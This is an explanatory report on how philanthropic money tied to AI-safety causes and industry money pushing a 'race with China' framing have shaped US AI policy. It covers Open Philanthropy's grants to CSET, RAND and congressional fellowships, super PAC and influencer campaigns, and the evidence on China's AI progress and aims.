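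## Open Philanthropy and AI safety experts in Washington

The AI debate also has large funders outside the technology industry. Much of the research and advocacy on catastrophic risks, such as AI-assisted biological attacks or humans losing control of advanced systems, depends on Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana.

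Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion to causes including malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare and AI. Other donors contributed over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which uses of money and effort do the most good. Many effective altruists think AI could cause human extinction and that preventing this should be a priority.

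### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017 the foundation gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board to help oversee safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the partnership to matter more than the money, and planned to ask later whether it had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". This is the only grant in this dispute through which the funder openly sought a say in what the recipient did.

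The same announcement disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later left OpenAI to found Anthropic with several colleagues, and Moskovitz invested in its first funding round in 2021. Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Daniela Amodei was by then Anthropic's president and Karnofsky's wife. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's four-person board. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

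Moskovitz told Politico that any return on the Anthropic investment would go to philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity (Washington Examiner, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). He therefore can't profit personally from Anthropic's success, but the charity will have more to give away if the company does well. As an Anthropic co-founder, Daniela Amodei presumably also held a large stake while her husband directed the foundation's AI strategy. These are conflicts of interest even if nobody acted on them.

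### What the grants paid for

The table covers the main grants in the dispute. The figures come from Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' grant pages, except the $11.8 million for fellowships in 2023, which comes from tax filings compiled in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

| Recipient | Grants and gifts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30m (March 2017) | $30m |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | $55m (January 2019), $8m (January 2021), $38.9m (August 2021) | $101.9m |
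| RAND, emerging technology | $5.5m (April 2023), $10.5m (October 2023), $2.5m (April 2024), $5m (July 2024), $6m (after July 2024), $2.5m (May 2025) | $32m |
| RAND, biosecurity | $14m | $14m |
| Policy fellowships | $2.9m (January 2022), $11.8m (2023) | $14.7m |

CSET is a think tank at Georgetown University, and Open Philanthropy has supplied almost all of its money. An exception is a $2 million grant in 2019 for its programme on AI and cybersecurity, listed in the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. Open Philanthropy said in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it was backing CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, partly because he was "unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies", and that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too soon, because regulation "could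 be premature and might be harmful at this time". Matheny left for the White House in March 2021, but Open Philanthropy committed another $38.9 million five months later.

In 2022 Matheny became president of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Open Philanthropy then made a series of gifts to RAND to be spent at his discretion. He used the first, described in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*, for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. The largest technology gift, $10.5 million, arrived in October 2023, the month of President Biden's executive order on AI (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). Open Philanthropy also gave $14 million for biosecurity on the same terms. It has no formal control over the research these gifts fund, but it gave that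 control to Matheny, whose views it already knew and liked.

The fellowships train people with technical backgrounds, help them find posts in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks, and pay their salaries. Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked at CSET, ran the first round as a consultant to Open Philanthropy and then turned it into a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Of the 15 fellows in 2022, two worked in the Senate, three in federal agencies and ten at think tanks and other nonprofits. Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the call for applications for the next round, offered most fellows $105,000 a year and listed drafting legislation among the duties of those in Congress.

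Horizon has since placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. In 2026 the Horizon Fellowship was recruiting for posts starting in 2027. The tax filings record $30.1 million in grants to Horizon for 2022 to 2024, of which Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or about 39%. Millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money for wealthy clients. The filings name the foundation but not its clients, so outsiders cannot tell how many independent donors Horizon has.

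### Grantees in government

The Examiner's 2026 article relies on documents about Ben Buchanan that were released under the Freedom of Information Act. Buchanan ran CSET's cybersecurity and AI project. While Matheny worked in the White House, he hired Buchanan through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government. Buchanan later helped design the Biden administration's limits on chip exports to China, a policy that Anthropic supports.

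Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. On this evidence, Open Philanthropy had helped build the institution that employed Buchanan but did not pay for the White House work. By contrast, the nonprofit Horizon pays its fellows while they work for a senator or an agency. The Examiner also cites a letter in which Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the chip limits. Anthropic wrote it in 2025, more than two years after the first of those limits took effect, so it is not evidence that the company shaped them.

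Less is known about what fellows did in Congress than about where they worked. Politico found that Horizon fellows worked for Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that companies should need a government licence to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was working on the licensing plan. Young's office said that its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said that its fellow had worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds chip factories and research.

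RAND's role is better documented. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist there, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the proposal was not final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel about existential risks. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

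Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, later wrote to Matheny about RAND's role in the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. He also wrote that the order adopted all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony.

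RAND described its contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Its spokesman said its job was to do and share research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). RAND also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Matheny, however, had told a staff meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action expected the following week. These accounts are consistent if Alstott's team did the drafting and Matheny stayed out of it. The overlap with Alstott's testimony is further evidence of RAND's involvement, but it doesn't show who first proposed each measure, because White House officials may have settled on some before he testified. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025.

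### The argument over extinction risk and licensing

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from the harms of existing systems, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Congress would legislate on AI only once before losing interest. On this view, the foundation had used its money to frame Washington's AI debate around the danger of extinction.

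The executive order is some evidence against this. Besides the reporting rules in Section 4, it had separate sections on workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy. The critics had also had access to the White House, where Venkatasubramanian had co-written the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The executive branch seems to have taken up concerns about catastrophe without dropping its other concerns. Congress has less time for any one subject, so the complaint may be truer there. Romney's reaction suggests that the testimony affected at least one senator, but nobody appears to have counted how many hearings or bills dealt with each kind of harm before and after the grants.

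Raji also argued that only a few companies could meet the demands of a licensing system, so it would entrench firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, replied that rules aimed at the most advanced models would burden exactly those firms and spare start-ups, which build less dangerous systems. Who is right depends on the size of the company. If compliance cost $5 million a year and the rule exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training, a start-up spending $50 million would pay nothing, as Levine said. But a challenger that had just reached $100 million would pay 5% of its training budget, while a leader spending $1 billion would pay 0.5%, which would favor the leader, as Raji argued.

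Leading companies did not agree on licensing either. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Anthropic was the company with the closest ties to the foundation, so it would have been odd for the foundation to promote licensing on its behalf. The executive order required reports, not licences, and Congress has not passed a licensing law.

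Cruz made a broader accusation in 2024, in letters to federal agencies about staff hired through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He claimed that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside" to advance an anti-competitive agenda. In his letter to RAND, he wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. The foundation's money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna, and it gave money to OpenAI rather than receiving it. His claims about personal ties were better supported, including Matheny's seats on Horizon's board and on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed the trust seat for conflicts and regarded him as financially disinterested.

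Other wealthy donors have used similar methods. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google with large investments in AI, indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Five of the largest technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). By comparison, the first class of fellows cost $2.9 million.

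### Whether the money changed anyone's mind

The people involved deny that funding affected their work. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had complied with all legal and ethics rules and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that Horizon refuses money from donors who want the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. Levine called the suggestion of a financial motive "misguided".

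The ethics rules permit a nonprofit to pay a congressional fellow even when its donors care about the legislation the fellow works on. Critics object to this practice itself, so following the rules does not fully answer them. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. Applied consistently, that standard would also restrict fellows paid by companies, trade bodies or Schmidt.

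The foundation's own documents are the best evidence of selection. When Open Philanthropy invited applications for the first fellowships in 2021, it listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities" as one of three things it was largely looking for. Longtermism is the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading moral priority. A 2022 version softened this by welcoming ideological diversity, and Politico noted that Horizon's later page on the programme dropped the language about shared interests. Horizon may well have recruited its own fellows without such a test, but the first 15 applied under it. Levine said that the foundation had played no active part in screening them. That may be accurate, since Zwetsloot ran the programme, but the foundation set the criterion.

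The fellows had shared interests but did not all hold the same opinions. One of the 2022 fellows went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group that works on the present-day harms Raji wanted Congress to address. Another helped run a government programme that distributed free Covid tests and masks. Some fellows have published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI, as the Washington Examiner reported in 2025.

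Selection is also the most likely explanation for Matheny and Alstott's views. Matheny had researched existential risk at the University of Oxford before Open Philanthropy put him in charge of CSET, and it cited his attention to risk as a reason for the grant. Alstott had already shown his licensing proposal to dozens of congressional staff when he sent it out in the month of the first RAND gift, so he had probably formed his opinion before the money could affect it. This is good evidence against the claim that the foundation bought their opinions, but it doesn't address the complaint that a single couple's fortune made those opinions much more prominent in Washington. The Examiner, which is critical of the foundation, draws the same distinction.

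The fellowships may have the longest-lasting effect, because they bring in people at the start of policy careers. The foundation expected most fellows to have no policy experience and hoped that some would stay in government. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow permanently, and the two fellows the Examiner described as working on chip exports both received offers to stay. As in Holman and Bruner's simulation, the funder's advantage could outlast the grants if the people it places hire and train others.

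No published document shows a grantee changing a conclusion to please the foundation. But the conditions for self-censorship exist, especially at CSET, which depended on one donor for nearly all of its income. The foundation also had to agree before the early fellowships could be renewed. CSET and RAND both say that funders do not influence their findings, but the nuclear analysts who admitted in confidential interviews to censoring themselves worked at institutions that could have said the same. Nobody seems to have conducted similar interviews with experts who depend on AI safety money.

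Comparing what grantees wrote before and after their grants would not settle the question by itself, because the funder's position also changed. In 2019 the foundation feared that regulating AI would be premature, and by 2023 its spokesman was defending rules for the most advanced models. ChatGPT was released between those dates, and many experts without the foundation's money also became more worried. A grantee who moved towards regulation may have been reacting to the same events as the donor, so a researcher would again need a comparison group without the money. For the fellowships, a natural comparison group is the offices that interviewed a fellow who then chose another host.

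## The argument that AI regulation would let China win

Critics of Open Philanthropy said its money had made extinction the central question in Washington's AI debate. Technology companies have spent heavily to present AI policy instead as a contest with China that the United States must win. This framing supports the argument that regulation would give China the lead, because rules would slow American companies while Chinese companies would not have to follow them. Companies facing new rules have used this argument since at least 2018. The argument could be right regardless of who pays to spread it, and some people who believe the United States is in a race with China have never depended on company money.

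### From Facebook's testimony to the federal AI plan

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a US defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that called the rivalry at least as important as the space race. By 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, had warned about talk of an "AI arms race". It found that the loudest voices came mostly from technology companies and the US defence establishment.

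*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article based on a May 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Hashim, Snell and Liu, traces how companies used this idea. Coefficient Giving funds Transformer and supports the journalism centre where the article's author is a resident, and it has an interest in a finding that the main argument against safety rules is self-serving. However, most of the evidence is public statements that anyone can check.

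Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate in 2018 after a political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained data on millions of the site's users. Senators wanted to know whether Facebook needed regulating. Zuckerberg called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if rules held back American work on technologies such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had jogged through Tiananmen Square while courting the Chinese government. His change of tone suited Facebook, which now wanted to avoid regulation, but China had published its AI plan in the meantime, and that could have changed his mind.

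*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI, found that industry witnesses often made the same appeal to hostile competition between countries. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to test their most powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. It was the first US proposal of its kind. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their assembly members and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already argued, in an essay against safety regulation, that Chinese dominance was the greatest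 risk of AI. According to Responsible Statecraft, he said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China in private. He may overstate his influence, but the effect he describes is why lobbyists choose this argument over others.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for different reasons than the website had given. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used, and would miss smaller ones that could be just as dangerous. The warnings about China may have helped build opposition in the legislature and the press, but the record doesn't show how much they contributed compared with the other objections.

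The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said in television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 that the United States was in an AI race with China and had to "protect America's competitive edge". Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and "give China an opportunity to surge ahead". The group's name does not mention Meta, which would have to comply with those state laws.

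OpenAI has used the race with China to argue for the widest range of policies. Its 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules for training data. As early as 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can match people at most kinds of work.) One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

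Altman supported regulation between those dates, telling the Senate in 2023 that it was "essential". AI Now points out that within fifteen months he was lobbying against a minor safety provision. He had been talking about a race with China since 2017, so the race alone cannot explain why he changed his position.

### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, took this argument into electoral politics. It wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws, and it promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found $125 million in federal filings from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The two founders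 gave $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity, and that it had no view into the network's operations.

Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, is a dark money group, so its donors can stay hidden and the public cannot see whose money paid for a particular advertisement. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported at the launch that the group would spend at least $10 million on issue advertising, mainly to argue for federal rules over state ones. The link between the two groups was open, since Leading the Future's two heads spoke for the new one.

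In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired on one way the group spent its money. SM4, a marketing agency working for Build American AI, had invited her to join a campaign, and several other social media video creators confirmed receiving similar invitations. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) reproduces long extracts from her article. The project campaigns against large technology companies, and its headline is imprecise about OpenAI's role, but the extracts come from Wired.

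Agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China's technological rise. An SM4 employee said the client wanted creators to mention "why beating China is so important". In the sample script, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI. The speaker says that if China succeeds, it could take American jobs and get "personal data from me and my kids", and ends with "I'm Team USA!!!" Build American AI had begun with creators who made videos about family life for left-leaning women. According to its briefing document, it now wanted left-leaning political commentators, business figures and men who post about their lifestyles.

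Wired also described two finished posts. Megan Linke, who posts about family and children's sport, explained how AI kept her organised and said it was important to "keep building it here in the US". Uche Madson told her 412,000 Instagram followers that the country should invest in American AI so that it "leads the way". Both women labelled the posts as advertisements, but neither named the advertiser, an offshoot of a super PAC with a position on state AI laws.

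Neither line that Wired quotes from these posts mentions China, so the evidence for the China script comes from the offers. The offers are still the clearest case of influence in the AI debate, because the client supplied the opinion along with the money. But the people involved were not experts, and nobody has measured whether their audiences believed them. Four weeks after the Wired article, OpenAI said in a statement that groups advocating on AI should be honest about whom they represent and should avoid astroturfing, which means disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one.

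Similar campaigns may have run on X. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers who had probably taken money to promote articles favourable to the AI industry, some of which defended selling chips to China. One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. Most posts named no sponsor, so the rest of the finding is inferred. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that criticises AI companies, publishes Model Republic.

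Leading the Future's election advertising mostly left out the race with China. Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns by the AI super PACs and found that many did not mention AI. One arm of the network praised a Utah Democrat who had "fought back against MAGA", and another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First, a rival network that Anthropic supports, also tailored its advertisements to each party's voters.

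The AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. Nearly a third went to the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline."

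Before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. Spending this way makes a donor look more powerful than it is. White (2026) shows this effect in the cryptocurrency industry in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. The industry's main super PAC announced that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Because the super PAC mostly backed likely winners, its high success rate does not show whether the money helped.

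Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, reports that the network passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, making much of its spending hard to follow. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

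### The same race, with different conclusions

President Biden's staff believed the United States was in an AI race with China, though they did not work for AI companies. The administration restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT and three years before Leading the Future spent any money. Axios wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China". Several officials who designed the chip limits had come from CSET. Its money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with its own ties to Anthropic, and not from a company.

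These officials still supported some regulation of American companies, as the reporting rules in Biden's executive order showed. The table compares the administration with some of the companies in Transformer's account.

| Who invoked the race | What they stood to gain | What they said it required |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Fewer rules on its products | Light regulation of technologies such as facial recognition |
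| Palantir and Scale AI | Pentagon contracts | More military spending on AI |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | Returns on AI start-ups | Defeat of SB 1047 |
| Anthropic | Weaker Chinese competitors | Tighter limits on chip sales |
| Nvidia | Chip sales in China | Looser limits on chip sales |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Data centres, government customers, training data | Faster building, more government purchases, looser copyright |
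| Biden administration | No product to sell | Limits on chip sales and safety reports from developers |

Each company used the same rivalry to argue for the policy that suited its business. Transformer chose its examples to make this point, so they are not a fair sample, and a company may honestly believe that its own success is good for the country. But the examples show that believing in the race settles very little about regulation. The Internet Governance Project (2026) even argues that describing AI as a race encourages the government to review and license American AI, because this framing turns a commercial technology into a matter of national security.

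The Trump administration used this argument to justify reversing Biden's AI policy. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said it showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. Lawfare reports that Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Sacks had invested in AI companies, and Vance's 2022 Senate campaign had received $15 million from the technology investor Peter Thiel, so both had financial ties to the industry, though they may have believed the argument anyway.

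### How close Chinese models are

The argument against regulation depends on the American lead being small, because a country that is years ahead would stay ahead despite some delay. The companies have good evidence that the lead is small. *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026) cites an April 2026 report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which found that Anthropic's best model led its closest Chinese rival by only 2.7%, down from a double-digit gap. Rosen writes for the American Enterprise Institute, one of the think tanks that Quincy accuses of hiding their donors, but the figure comes from Stanford.

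A gap measured in time is more useful than a gap in test scores, which is hard to interpret. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated in December that the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best public American ones. The research group Epoch AI put the gap between downloadable and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Neither comparison includes American companies' unreleased models, so the real lead is probably longer.

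The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. Estimates cited by the Hudson Institute, a think tank that wants to preserve this advantage, suggest that Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 advanced AI chips in 2026, measured in equivalents of one Nvidia model, against 6.89 million for the United States. Brookings, whose donors include several large American AI companies, compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, with the roughly $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. Chinese developers have stayed close with a small fraction of the resources, which suggests that American companies' lead is not limited by the size of their budgets.

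### What regulation would cost

A rule can cost money, delay a release or slow research, and these have very different effects on the American lead over China. A rule that cost the four American companies a combined $1 billion a year would take about 0.15% of their planned spending. The expense would be harder on a small challenger, but the argument that China would overtake the United States doesn't depend on start-ups' legal costs.

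Delay is a more serious problem. Suppose American developers are three months ahead, and a new law makes them test each finished model for one month before releasing it. Their lead in public models falls from three months to two. It then stays at two, because each later model is also only one month late. Research can continue during the test, so the lead inside the laboratories may not change.

A rule that slowed research would do more damage over time. If it cut the speed of American progress by 10%, American developers would make 10.8 months' worth of progress in a year while Chinese developers made 12. The lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year and disappear in two and a half years. This assumes that Chinese companies would keep their speed even if American progress slowed. If they learn partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, slower American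 progress would also slow them, and the lead would last longer.

SB 1047 was mostly about testing, so the warning that it would let China take the lead was weak, unless the threat of lawsuits would have made companies avoid ambitious research. The warning is stronger for limits on building data centres, because they reduce the computing power that gives the United States its advantage. The United States would lose its lead fastest if it alone banned training larger models.

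China also regulates AI. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public. These rules largely aim to control political content and may not slow research much. But they mean that American companies would not be the only ones that need approval, and Chinese models reached their present position while the rules were in force.

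The argument also depends on a judgement about harm. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI system may not do what people intend. He may be right about some military systems, but company experience is no better a guide to this judgement than to how much evidence a government needs.

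### What China is aiming for

The United States and China may not be pursuing the same goal, which makes it unclear what winning would mean. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national plan for the technology, aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state programme to build AGI.

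American researchers have told lawmakers much the same. Andrew Lohn, who has worked at CSET, testified in April 2026 to a commission that advises Congress on China. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, said that China "appears to be competing in a different AI race", while American companies pursue the most capable systems whatever the cost. According to Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee that month that China was running several races at once, including one to put AI to practical use. Chan wrote in his testimony that the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing power and AGI were all that mattered. He still recommended export controls and help for data centre construction.

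Some evidence points the other way. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Their companies invest far less than American ones, but they also have access to fewer chips, and their plans could change if they could get more. Government documents may also leave out what a government most wants to keep secret.

If China is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy, the warnings have focused on the wrong kind of rule. Safety tests for a handful of the most powerful models would hardly affect how quickly American hospitals and factories adopt AI, while rules on particular uses, which IBM preferred, could affect it a good deal. If the contest is over adoption, Zuckerberg's 2018 claim about facial recognition makes more sense than the campaign against SB 1047 did. Safety tests matter more to the competition if the first country to reach AGI gains a lasting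 advantage, as many of Biden's officials and several AI companies assumed.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" built and promoted almost entirely by American actors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes him and warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the story takes hold. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which declares a race for global dominance, had made life harder for people in China who argue for safety rules. One remark cannot show how Chinese policy is made, but this one suggests that the argument could help bring about the danger it describes.

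### The charge that China feeds opposition to AI

Supporters of the industry also accuse its opponents of taking hidden money. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May 2026 that opposition to data centres was partly "foreign-sourced dark money". Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a giant data centre planned for Utah, claimed to have irrefutable evidence that two local organisations were working for the Chinese government. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that tax documents for one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, show revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. O'Leary later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit, according to *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026).

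OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned. One produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other attacked American tariffs and was linked to a network that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI "found no evidence of meaningful breakout", meaning that hardly anybody outside the operation passed the material on. This finding is more credible because OpenAI needs data centres and would have gained from reporting a powerful campaign against them.

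In August X reported a suspected Chinese operation of 200,000 accounts, about 200 of which had posted about AI and energy. Walker (2026), in *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, notes that X's owner, Elon Musk, also depends on data centres. The security company Alethea found Russian, Chinese and Iranian media spreading criticism of data centres, but told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact. Much of what it collected was accurate reporting by American outlets such as PBS and Reuters that foreign accounts had reposted.

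Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, reviewed the main claims and found slightly more evidence for one of them. A billionaire sympathetic to the Chinese Communist Party funds a network of fringe American groups, some of which have campaigned against data centres and helped to block them in one or two places. This is a real funding channel, and disclosure would be as useful here as in the case of Build American AI, but it is far too small to explain the national shift against data centres. In Heatmap's polls, voters were evenly split in August 2025 on having a data centre nearby, but by May 2026 71% were against it and 21% in favour. In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

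The accusation has consequences even without good evidence. Semafor reports that in June the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked the FBI for a briefing on foreign propaganda against data centres, and that another Republican lawmaker called for legal action against nonprofits he said China was backing. American Edge's Doug Kelly wrote that Beijing was trying to "talk us into handcuffing ourselves". A local group with no foreign money now has reason to worry about an investigation if it speaks up.

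Chinese state media has used the same technique in reverse. A month after the Wired article, People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) presented the story of Build American AI as proof that Americans exaggerate the threat from China. Wired's reporting is no less accurate because a Chinese government outlet used it, and complaints about electricity bills can be true even if a Chinese account repeats them.

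### Company leaders who want to slow down

By September 2026, the heads of several AI companies were publicly supporting a slower pace. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that subscribers had sued the companies, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to collusion. That month, Brookings addressed the question raised by this change in *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). The United States and China also agreed to hold talks on AI, which weakens the claim that China would never accept limits, though the talks are still far from a treaty.

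On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Brockman was still one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which opposes regulation that would "constrain" AI. The same day, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

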